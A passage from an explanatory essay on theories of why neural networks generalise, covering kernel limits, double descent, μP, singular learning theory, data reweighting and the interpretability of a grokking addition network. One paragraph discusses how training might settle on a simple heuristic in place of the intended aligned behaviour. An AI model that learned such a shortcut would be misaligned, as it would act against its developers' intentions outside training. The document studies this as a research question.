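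Simon and colleagues hypothesise that learning strong patterns first helps generalisation. A pattern shared by thousands of photographs is stronger than one that appears by accident in a few, so if training stops early enough, the network will have learned the common pattern and little of the accidental one. The researchers also report that ordinary nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and that small starting weights, more layers, noisier training steps and weight decay all strengthen this tendency.

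However, a strong pattern is not always relevant. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, the link between grass and the label "cow" may be the strongest pattern in the data, and a network that learns strong patterns first would then learn that link first.

### Very wide networks

The other standard simplification keeps the nonlinear steps but assumes that the parameters stay close to their starting values, θ₀. The network's output is then approximately a straight-line function of the parameters:

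f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that this approximation becomes exact for networks of infinite width, if the weights are scaled in the usual way. Training then depends on the data only through the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on one photograph, x′, changes the network's output for another, x. The step moves the parameters along ∇f(x′) in proportion to the error on x′, which changes the output for x in proportion to K(x, x′). If K is large for two photographs of cows, learning to label one greatly helps the network label the other. The architecture and starting weights determine the kernel, which stays fixed throughout training, so theorists can write the inductive bias of these networks as a formula.

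With squared error as the loss, training the network amounts to kernel regression, an older method whose test error theorists can calculate. They again divide the task into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that says how readily the kernel picks it up. With n training examples and no regularisation, the network learns a share of roughly

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

of pattern i, where κ takes whatever value makes all the shares add up to n. Suppose there are ten patterns with an eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand with an eigenvalue of 0.001. With 20 training examples, κ is about 0.091. The network learns about 92% of each of the ten favoured patterns and about 1% of each of the others. It will generalise well if the true rule consists of favoured patterns and badly if it doesn't. Because the shares have a fixed total, a kernel that favours some patterns must neglect others.

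In *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, Simon (2021) compared theoretical predictions of generalisation with the results of networks trained on four Boolean functions, which are yes-or-no rules about strings of bits. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones across a range of training-set sizes, which no error bound has achieved. But to make the prediction, the theorist has to know the true function, or at least how much of it lies in each pattern. This is easy for bit strings, whereas nobody can write down the function that maps the pixels of a photograph to the answer "cow".

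### Double descent in linear regression

Double descent also occurs in linear models, so theorists can work out its cause. The test error peaks where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Statistics textbooks traditionally described only the fall and rise in error before this point, not the second fall after it.

In linear regression on n examples with p uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs, gradient descent from zero finds the best fit, or the one with the smallest weights if several are perfect. If the labels contain random errors with variance 1, fitting those errors adds p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error on new data when p is well below n, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is well above it. The table gives the values for 100 training examples.

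| Number of inputs | Error added by fitting noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 inputs, essentially one set of weights fits all 100 labels, and it usually needs huge positive and negative weights to reproduce the label errors. These weights make predictions on new examples much worse. With 1,000 inputs, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the smallest of them spreads the label errors thinly over many directions. A new example is unlikely to line up with those directions, so the memorised errors hardly affect its prediction.

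The total error also depends on how well the model captures the true pattern, which a small model may miss and a large one may shrink, so whether the largest model is best depends on the data. But the calculation explains how a model can fit every wrong label in its training set and still predict well. Zhang's experiments with random labels had made this an urgent question.

### Networks that learn features

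The neural tangent kernel leaves out feature learning. In the infinite-width limit that Jacot's group studied, each hidden unit responds to a given input almost exactly as it did before training. Real networks change their internal representations a great deal, so they often need less data than the kernel theory predicts, especially when the answer depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. If only one combination of a thousand inputs matters, a network can turn its first-layer weights towards that combination and then learn a simple rule. A network with fixed features can't do this, and theorists have proved that it needs more examples on such tasks.

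Whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on how its output is scaled. In a network with one hidden layer of N units, the output can be the sum of the units' contributions divided by either √N or N. Suppose the output has to change by about 1 and the units change in a coordinated way. If the sum is divided by √N, it must change by about √N, so each unit has to change by only about 1/√N. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01 per unit, too little to alter what the unit detects. Theorists call this the lazy regime. If the sum is divided by N, each unit has to change by about 1, which is substantial, and theorists call this the rich regime.

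Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both regimes in a single finite network. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a target network with three. When the researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the target used. When they multiplied its output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved and did not cluster around those directions.

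Theories of the rich regime are often called mean-field theories, because they describe how the whole population of hidden units shifts rather than what any individual unit does. For some years they covered only networks with one hidden layer, but researchers have since extended them to any depth. They lack some of the kernel theory's power, since there is no general formula for the test error of a feature-learning network, and the known exact solutions cover only special cases, such as random inputs with a target that depends on a few directions in input space.

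### Tuning large models on small ones

The work on scaling has had one clear practical success, which concerns the learning rate η, the step size used in training. A developer has to choose it before training a large model. If it is too small, training wastes computing time, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Trying several values at full size would multiply the cost. The developer also cannot reuse the best value from a small model, because under the usual conventions the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

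Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others asked how each hyperparameter should change with width. They wrote the learning rate as η₀ · Nᶜ, where N is the width and the exponent c may differ between layers, and wrote the size of the starting weights in the same form. They found that every choice of exponents for which training neither blows up nor stalls leads to a limit in which the features either stay fixed, as in the neural tangent kernel, or change during training. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is the choice that lets the features in every layer change as much as possible without blowing up.

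Under μP, the best η₀ is nearly the same for narrow and wide networks, so a developer can find it on a small model and use it to calculate the settings for a large one. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the learning rate for hidden layers should be inversely proportional to width. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 8,192 should be about 0.0003. In tests with transformers, the networks behind language models, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard conventions, while the best η₀ barely changed under μP.

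The theory does not fully explain why this works so well. It describes the limit of infinite width, but the method is useful for real models only because the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. Researchers have begun to explain this speed by showing that a few statistics of the network settle early. Related work finds that doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, often leaves the path of training almost unchanged. For Adam and similar methods, theorists argue that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the number of examples per step.

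μP helps developers train capable models more cheaply, which lends some support to a mild version of the capability claim. It doesn't show that theory is necessary, since developers were training large models before it existed. And it has no bearing on what a model learns. The exponents would be the same for a classifier trained on cows in meadows as for one trained on cows everywhere, although only one of these classifiers is likely to cope with a beach.

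### A theory that follows the actual training run

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) claim to have removed the main restriction of the kernel theory. They let the kernel change as the network learns features and add up its effects along the actual training path.

Litman and Guo describe the network's errors on the n training examples as a single list of numbers. Training quickly removes some patterns of error from this list, which they call the signal channel, and never touches others, which they call the reservoir. They prove that nothing in the reservoir can affect the network's output on any test example, because training can change an output only by changing the parameters, and the patterns in the reservoir never changed them.

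The theorem is correct but explains less than it may seem to. Errors in the reservoir are those the network has not fitted. If a network trained on squared error fits every training label exactly, as Zhang's networks effectively did, no label noise remains in its reservoir. All the noise has passed through the signal channel, and it is still not known why it does so little harm there.

Litman and Guo's answer for the signal channel relies on the small random batches of examples used for each training step. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time T. The random differences between batches push in varying directions and largely cancel, so their effect grows only as √T. After 10,000 steps of one unit each, a steady push has moved a parameter 10,000 units, while a random walk has typically moved it about 100.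 But the noise in a fixed training set also exerts a small steady push, because the same wrong labels keep coming back. To show that this push is weak, Litman and Guo have to assume that replacing two training examples would barely change the gradients. This assumption needs a separate justification for each training method, as with the bounds based on training paths.

A further theorem states that, for squared error, the movement of the training outputs exactly determines the movement of the test outputs, even if the kernel changes a lot. Litman and Guo checked this on a network whose kernel drifted by up to 4.8 times its original size. The calculated changes in the test outputs correlated with the real ones at 0.991, with a relative error of 16.5%. However, the calculation uses the network's gradients on the test inputs throughout training, so it can reconstruct a finished run but cannot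 forecast a new one. Language models also don't train on squared error, and for other losses the theory leaves a remainder. The derivations of double descent and several other well-known effects rely on the older assumption of a frozen kernel.

The most testable product of the theory is a change to the training rule. In a batch of b examples, the new rule updates a parameter only if

μ² > σ² / (b − 1)

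where μ is the average gradient for that parameter and σ² is the variance of the gradient across the batch. With 33 examples, the rule allows the update if the standard deviation is four times the average, and blocks it if it is six times. The aim is to ignore changes that only a few examples call for. Litman and Guo compared their rule with AdamW, a standard method:

- On division with remainders (modulo 97), a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW.
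- On a physics equation with noisy starting data, a network reached the target error in 1,400 steps, compared with 3,300 for the best-tuned version of AdamW.
- A language model with half a billion parameters learned human preferences from data in which 30% of the preferences were reversed. Its final accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 56.6%.

These are useful gains, and they suggest that disagreement between examples is a good sign of noise. But the tasks are small, and most contain noise that the researchers added. A better training rule also doesn't establish that the theory explains why ordinary training works. Nor would the rule remove a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass they stand on. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass, the examples agree about grass, and the rule allows the update.

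Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, extends Litman and Guo's theory and proves that no such theory can predict a network's performance on every possible distribution of test inputs from the training record alone, even if that record is complete. Suppose a trained model with two weights outputs the sum of its two inputs, and the new inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both belong to the positive class. The model outputs 2 for the first and −2 for the second, so it classifies only the first correctly, and the training record does not show which of them will appear in the test data. Amir concludes that predicting generalisation requires extra assumptions about how the training data relate to the test data.

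### Is the missing theory about data?

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed Simon's programme in *Quick Paper Review* in April 2026. Chan found the argument that some theory will exist more convincing than the argument that it will be broad or useful. In Chan's view, the research had mostly explained known facts and led to more research of the same kind. Chan considered μP the notable exception, but thought researchers could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers had also told Chan that academic theories of this kind did not help them with large language models. Chan also pointed out that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside a given network, so it could not be used to audit one.

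Within days, Chan partly withdrew this judgement. On rereading the work on infinitely wide networks, Chan realised that μP had grown out of several years of research on how signals pass through random networks, and was not one researcher's isolated discovery. The field therefore had at least one tradition that built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. Chan still thought it far from established that a theory would explain why training generalises or which features a network will learn. Both positions seem right. μP shows that the method can work, but it does not address the question that matters for reliability.

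A commenter on the review suggested that if theorists understand the learning process fairly well but still can't explain large language models, they are probably missing a theory of data. Similarly, knowing how single neurons work doesn't explain a brain, but it does show how much of the explanation must lie elsewhere. On this view, researchers need a way to describe what real text and images have in common, and to explain why, for instance, writing Python is closer to writing Ruby than to designing a jet turbine.

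Chan replied that the failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another kind to succeed, and that generalisation depends on the learner as well as the data. Earlier experiments support the second point. Changing only the labels ruined generalisation in Zhang's networks, and networks of different designs would learn different rules from Geirhos's pictures of stars and moons. A theory that covers only the data or only the learner would leave one of these effects unexplained.

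Simon and colleagues agree that both are necessary and count a theory of natural data among their ten open problems. They know some of what such a theory would include. Word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and images and text both have a hierarchical structure, with small parts making up larger ones. But no one has a description of natural data good enough to put into the equations.

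Several other open problems concern the tools described above. Theorists have no general, solvable model of a network that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its parameters, as real networks are. Most assume that a finite network approximates an infinite one, but they have not proved this or stated it precisely. They cannot calculate the exponents in scaling laws from the data and architecture, or explain why Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent. They also have no agreed measure of when two networks have learned similar representations, and no formal definition of a feature, which mechanistic interpretability would need to describe rigorously what a network has learned. Simon and colleagues expect answers within about a decade.

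Their list also includes the question of what kind of simplicity training favours, which the error bounds left unanswered. Most theorists believe that training favours simple functions, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have characterised this preference precisely only in very specific settings. They do not know whether deep learning in general minimises any single kind of complexity, or whether the right measure would be program length, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else.

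## Singular learning theory: how training may choose between solutions

Singular learning theory offers one account of what kind of simplicity training favours. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for more than two decades, mostly for Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs every possible setting of the parameters instead of following one path through them. The theory treats a solution as simpler when more of the nearby settings perform almost as well, and it predicts when Bayesian learning will favour a simple, slightly inaccurate solution over a complicated, accurate one. Its theorems do not cover gradient descent, but experiments on small networks have matched some of its predictions.

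### Many settings, one network

Networks with different parameter settings often compute exactly the same function. If two hidden units swap places, along with all their connections, the output doesn't change. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. In a chain of two weights, a and b, only the product matters, so a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same result as a = 1 and b = 6. The settings that fit the data best in this case form a curve instead of a single point.

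Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which each setting of the parameters gives a different function and any small change to them noticeably alters the predictions. As data accumulate, the plausible settings shrink to a small ellipsoid around the best one, and every parameter adds the same amount to the model's complexity. Models without these properties are singular. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, most classical results assume regularity, and layered neural networks are not regular. The classical formulas therefore count parameters towards a network's complexity even when they make no difference to its predictions.

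Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, is a measure of complexity that counts only what the data determine. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. If the excess loss for two parameters is u² + v², these settings form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of (u + v)², where a change in u can cancel a change in v. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is only 1/2.

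Each direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one in which it stays flat adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters has a λ of d/2, while a singular one can have a far lower value. Researchers call λ the local learning coefficient when they measure it around a particular solution. It is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss. This connects λ to the description-length bounds, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explores the connection.

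*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in Bayesian learning, a network that can represent the true rule exactly has an expected excess loss of about λ/n on new data. For a regular model with ten million parameters and a million examples, the formula gives 5, which would make the model useless. For a singular model of the same size with a λ of 10,000, it gives 0.01. A huge network therefore does not have to overfit. But the formula does not show that λ is small for networks trained on real photographs.

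### The price of complexity

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, φ(w), over the parameter settings, w. It then multiplies the prior by e^(−nL_n(w)), the probability that the setting gives to the n training labels, where L_n is the average training loss in natural-log units. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior. The posterior probability of a region U of parameter space is proportional to

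Z_n(U) = ∫_U e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The region's free energy is −ln Z_n(U), so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe showed that, for large n and under certain technical conditions,

F_n(U) = nL_n(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + remainder

Here w* is the best setting in the region, and nL_n(w*) is its total loss on the training data. The second term, λ ln n, penalises complexity. The multiplicity, m, is another property of the region's geometry, and its term grows very slowly (ln ln n is only 2.6 for a million examples). The remainder includes the effect of the prior and does not grow with n.

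The first two terms follow from the definition of λ. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing to the integral. The remaining settings occupy a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and each contributes about e^(−nL_n(w*)). Multiplying the volume by this contribution and taking the negative logarithm gives nL_n(w*) + λ ln n.

The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, but the penalty for complexity grows only as ln n. A simple solution can therefore be more probable than a complex one when n is small and less probable when n is large. Suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its learning coefficient is 10 lower. If the smaller terms cancel, the logarithm of the odds in its favour is 10 ln n − 0.01n, which is positive until n reaches about 9,100 examples.

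| Training examples | Advantage from simplicity | Cost of inaccuracy | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.1 | 1 | +45.1 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 10 | +59.1 |
| 9,000 | 91.0 | 90 | +1.0 |
| 9,500 | 91.6 | 95 | −3.4 |
| 20,000 | 99.0 | 200 | −101.0 |

The switch is abrupt. The odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 9,000 examples and 30 to 1 against it at 9,500.

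### A shortcut that the data rule out

Singular learning theory suggests that a cow classifier might learn to detect grass even when some of its training photographs show cows elsewhere.

Suppose one training photograph in 500 shows a cow on sand. The grass rule gives the right answer a probability of 0.7% on these photographs, which adds about 5 to the loss on each, or 0.01 to the average loss over the whole set. The table also assumes that the two rules do equally well on all other photographs and that the cow rule's coefficient is 10 higher. The posterior favours the grass rule until there are about 9,100 photographs, of which 18 show a cow on sand. If only one photograph in 5,000 shows a cow on sand, the crossover comes at about 117,000 photographs, including 23 of cows on sand. In this example, the number of counterexamples matters much more than their share of the data.

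Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to alignment. Even if the behaviour a developer intends has a lower loss on the training data than any other, it may involve many special cases and fine moral distinctions. A heuristic that gets nearly all the training cases right could be much simpler, and training might settle on it instead. They add that pruning a model or rounding its weights, for example to fit it on a phone, also reduces accuracy to make the model simpler, and could make the problem worse. This is a possible cause of misalignment, but how likely it is depends on the losses and coefficients of the competing behaviours, which they do not give.

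### A test on small transformers

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for this trade-off in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs. Each input was eight random numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, together called a task, stayed the same throughout a sequence. The model did not see them, so it had to infer them from earlier pairs to predict the next output.

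The researchers trained each model on tasks from a fixed list, with a different list length for each model, from one task to 32,768. They trained one more model with a new task for every sequence. A model can handle a fixed list in two ways. It can memorise the tasks and work out which of them fit the pairs so far, which is the most accurate method for listed tasks but works poorly on others. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task but is slightly less accurate on listed ones. As the list gets longer, the difference in accuracy shrinks and memorising should become more complex.

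The theory therefore predicts that models with short lists will memorise them straight away, models with medium lists will use ridge regression first and memorise later, and models with long lists will stay with ridge regression for a very long time. This is what happened. With lists of 16 to 128 tasks, the models' error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they memorised the list. The error was lowest at step 2,570 for the list of 16 and step 14,700 for the list of 128, out of 150,000 steps. With 362 tasks or more, the models learned ridge regression and kept it.

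So longer training made some models worse at new tasks. The simple solution generalised here, but in the cow example the simple solution was the shortcut. A low learning coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside the training distribution.

No formula gives the coefficient of a trained transformer, so Carroll and colleagues estimated it. They ran gradient descent with added noise from the trained setting w*, with a weak pull back towards it, and recorded the loss at the settings it visited:

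λ̂ = nβ · (average L_n(w) − L_n(w*))

The factor nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The more low-loss parameters there are near w*, the less the loss rises and the lower the estimate. For models that had memorised their list, the estimate rose with the length of the list. It overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the length where models began to learn ridge regression first. This fits the theory, but the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that the models had memorised the longer lists only approximately.

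The formula fits another result less well. It implies that every model trained on a finite list of tasks should eventually memorise the list, because the term for inaccuracy comes to outweigh the others. Models trained on 362 tasks or more never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may have lacked the capacity, trained for too short a time or lost the ability to change, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here. In other experiments, networks memorise first and generalise later, with no loss of accuracy. The trade-off between the formula's two main terms does not explain this order, so an explanation would have to involve the smaller terms.

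### Choosing the solution by changing the data

If the data determine which solution wins, developers may be able to steer training by changing the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose a method for doing so. It relies on susceptibilities, which measure how some property of the model, φ, would respond if one training example x had slightly more weight:

χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L)

Here ℓ_x is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over settings sampled near the trained one. If settings that do unusually badly on x also tend to have a high φ, giving x more weight makes those settings less likely and lowers φ. A researcher can use the susceptibilities of all the examples to calculate the smallest reweighting that should produce a desired change.

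Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with three million parameters. They targeted its induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" appeared earlier. When they left the relevant tokens out of the loss, the circuit barely formed. It formed sooner when they gave those tokens two or four times their normal weight.

The second experiment used small transformers that learned to tell whether a string of brackets was properly nested. The training set left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training string right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. On the missing strings, 100 models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy, because most of them counted. The researchers then used susceptibilities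 to choose extra training strings that should make one rule or the other more complex. One set lowered the average to 0.4%, with all 100 new models counting. Another set raised it to 49.7%.

Both rules give the same answer for every extra string, so the researchers changed what the models learned without showing them any example that distinguished the rules. This is strong evidence that the theory captures something about real training. But the second set, which was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting rule, lowered the coefficients of both rules, with a larger drop for nesting. The calculation assumes tiny changes to the data, and these were larger.

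In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Such models tend to prefer long answers with elaborate formatting. On a test called RM-Bench, when the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the original model chose correctly 42.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers reweighted its 74,508 training pairs and retrained it, this rose to 56.6%. When the better answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

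These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers used RM-Bench to calculate the weights. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. The improvement was also uneven, at 36 points for chat and 0.3 for code. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished model, gained 13.2 points on the same kind of question with a different reward model. Developers therefore do not need singular learning theory to reduce this bias. One advantage of patterning is that it weights individual examples. When accuracy dropped sharply on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, Wang and colleagues traced the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation.

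### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The main objection is that the theorems concern Bayesian learning, while neural networks are trained by gradient descent. The Bayesian posterior assigns probability to every region of parameter space, however far apart the regions are. Gradient descent starts at one point and follows the slope of the loss downhill, so it may end up in a narrow basin nearby and never reach a broad one elsewhere.

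Defenders reply that gradient descent and Bayesian learning are closer than they appear. *Math for AI safety* cites a derivation showing that gradient descent with small random batches approximates a Bayesian update rule. With the right amount of added noise, gradient descent can also sample from the posterior. Neither result shows that ordinary training favours regions in proportion to their posterior probability. Better evidence comes from the experiments with randomly drawn parameters that Wilson cites, and from the bracket experiment, which altered real training in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet themselves call the correspondence a hypothesis, not a theorem.

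Theorists also disagree about whether the formula applies to data sets of realistic size. It describes what happens as n grows without limit, and the remainder it neglects may be large. In the crossover example, the simple solution's advantage never exceeds 59.1, so a difference of 60 in the remainder could keep it from ever becoming the more probable solution under the posterior. Differences of that size arise easily in large networks. If one region is just 0.006% narrower than another in each of a million free directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of e^60. Critics suspect that simple functions already have most of their advantage in the prior, before the λ ln n term matters. Defenders answer that physicists often use such expansions successfully outside the range where they are proved, and that researchers have to find out by experiment when they hold.

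Those experiments depend on measuring λ accurately, which is difficult in large models. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides test cases for which researchers can calculate the true coefficient, but they cannot check estimates this way for a large language model. Ji and colleagues examined the standard method on the billion-parameter Pythia model. The sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate did not describe the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When they stayed within the region where predictions hold steady, the estimate grew about 16-fold as they made the sampling 100 times more sensitive to small rises in loss, instead of settling on a value.

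Their estimates still carried some information. They ranked the model's 144 components by estimated coefficient and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 for artificial strings of brackets and 0.16 for brackets in natural text. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open question which quantities distinguish the different solutions that training can reach, with the loss and the local learning coefficient as candidates.

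Even an exact coefficient would not show which rule a model had learned. In the bracket experiment, the researchers knew both rules in advance, so they could sort the models by testing them on strings for which the rules gave different answers.

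## Explaining generalisation by reading the learned mechanism

When nobody knows which rules a network might have learned, researchers can try to work out the rule from its weights and internal activity. They have done this thoroughly for a few small networks, the best-known being a transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number. Nobody has done the same for a large language model, and two leading research teams no longer treat doing so as their main goal.

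### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. In this arithmetic, 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, going through the whole training set 40,000 times, and tested it on the rest.

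The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for thousands more passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, it rose to nearly 100%. An engineer who stopped at 5,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Alethea Power and others had first reported it in 2022, in transformers trained on similar tasks.

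The algorithm that the network ends up with works like a clock. Adding hours on a clock face means turning the hand by one amount and then by another, and the wrapping round happens by itself. The network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Its middle layers then combine the two inputs using the standard formulas for adding angles:

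cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer gives each possible answer, c, a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° on the circle and 50 is at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, which is the position of 37. But 45 is at 207.1°, so its score is almost as high. The network distinguishes 37 from 45 by adding up the scores for all five frequencies, which are all high only for the correct answer. The table gives the five frequencies equal weight for simplicity.

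| Possible answer to 100 + 50 | Score at frequency 14 | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they replaced its outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the idealised algorithm did better than the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that the output layer uses (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

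### How the algorithm formed

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the algorithm starts to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for answers it had previously memorised.

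For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the algorithm formed, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss then dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

The delay occurred because the memorised solution was still there. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised solution adds noise to the outputs, which badly hampers the general algorithm. Weight decay eventually removes the memorised solution, because the general algorithm solves the task with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and the training and test losses fell together.

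The formulas for adding angles prove that the network's algorithm is right for every pair, including those the network never saw in training. They also show which parts of the network matter, and so what damage would make it fail. An error bound would explain none of this. With roughly 227,000 parameters stored at 32 bits each, the description-length bound would add about 2,600 percentage points to the training error. Even if somebody could write the algorithm as a 1,000-bit program, the bound would still add about 30 points.

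The proof covers the idealised algorithm, which the network only approximates. The researchers could also test all 12,769 pairs, so nobody needed the explanation to trust the network. An explanation like this would be much more valuable for a network with too many possible inputs to test.

Later work found the same kind of algorithm in some other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) identified it in a network of a different design and confirmed, by altering the weights, that accuracy depended on the frequencies. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had found that different training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Knowing how one network adds is therefore only a clue to how another does. The task also matters. In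 *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the measure that best tracked progress on addition was different from the best one for multiplication.

### Why large models are harder to read

The analysis took a great deal of manual work, even though the network had only one layer, 512 hidden neurons and a single task. The researchers could also recognise the sines and cosines they found, but nobody has a comparable formula for recognising a cow or answering a legal question.

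A large model first has to be divided into parts that people can understand separately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one of the field's main unsolved problems, because single neurons and larger components often seem to have several roles. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

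Many researchers tried to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The rewriting is never exact, so the features leave out some of what the model computes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on the method for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team says that it made the rewriting more accurate but could not tell how accurate it needed to be, or what the remaining error meant.

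The team also tested whether a classifier built from a few of these understandable features would generalise better to unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary one. They expected that it would, but it mostly did not. The cow classifier could therefore use features with sensible names and still do badly on photos taken at a beach.

Another difficulty is that researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the inputs they have examined. A unit that responds to grass in every farm photograph might also respond to a green carpet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a writer using the name testingthewaters points out that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. An explanation checked only on familiar prompts may not do that. This problem did not arise in the addition network, because the researchers could check every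 possible input.

Researchers also have no accepted definition of what they are looking for. Features have no formal definition yet, though learning mechanics may eventually supply one, and the larger units, called circuits, are no better defined. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), an essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius, considers the idea that training selects circuits much as evolution selects organisms. The idea leads to very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit. Two researchers could therefore examine the same model, divide it into different circuits and disagree about what it had learned.

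### Two teams change their priorities

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, now heads the team at Google DeepMind. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and he saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

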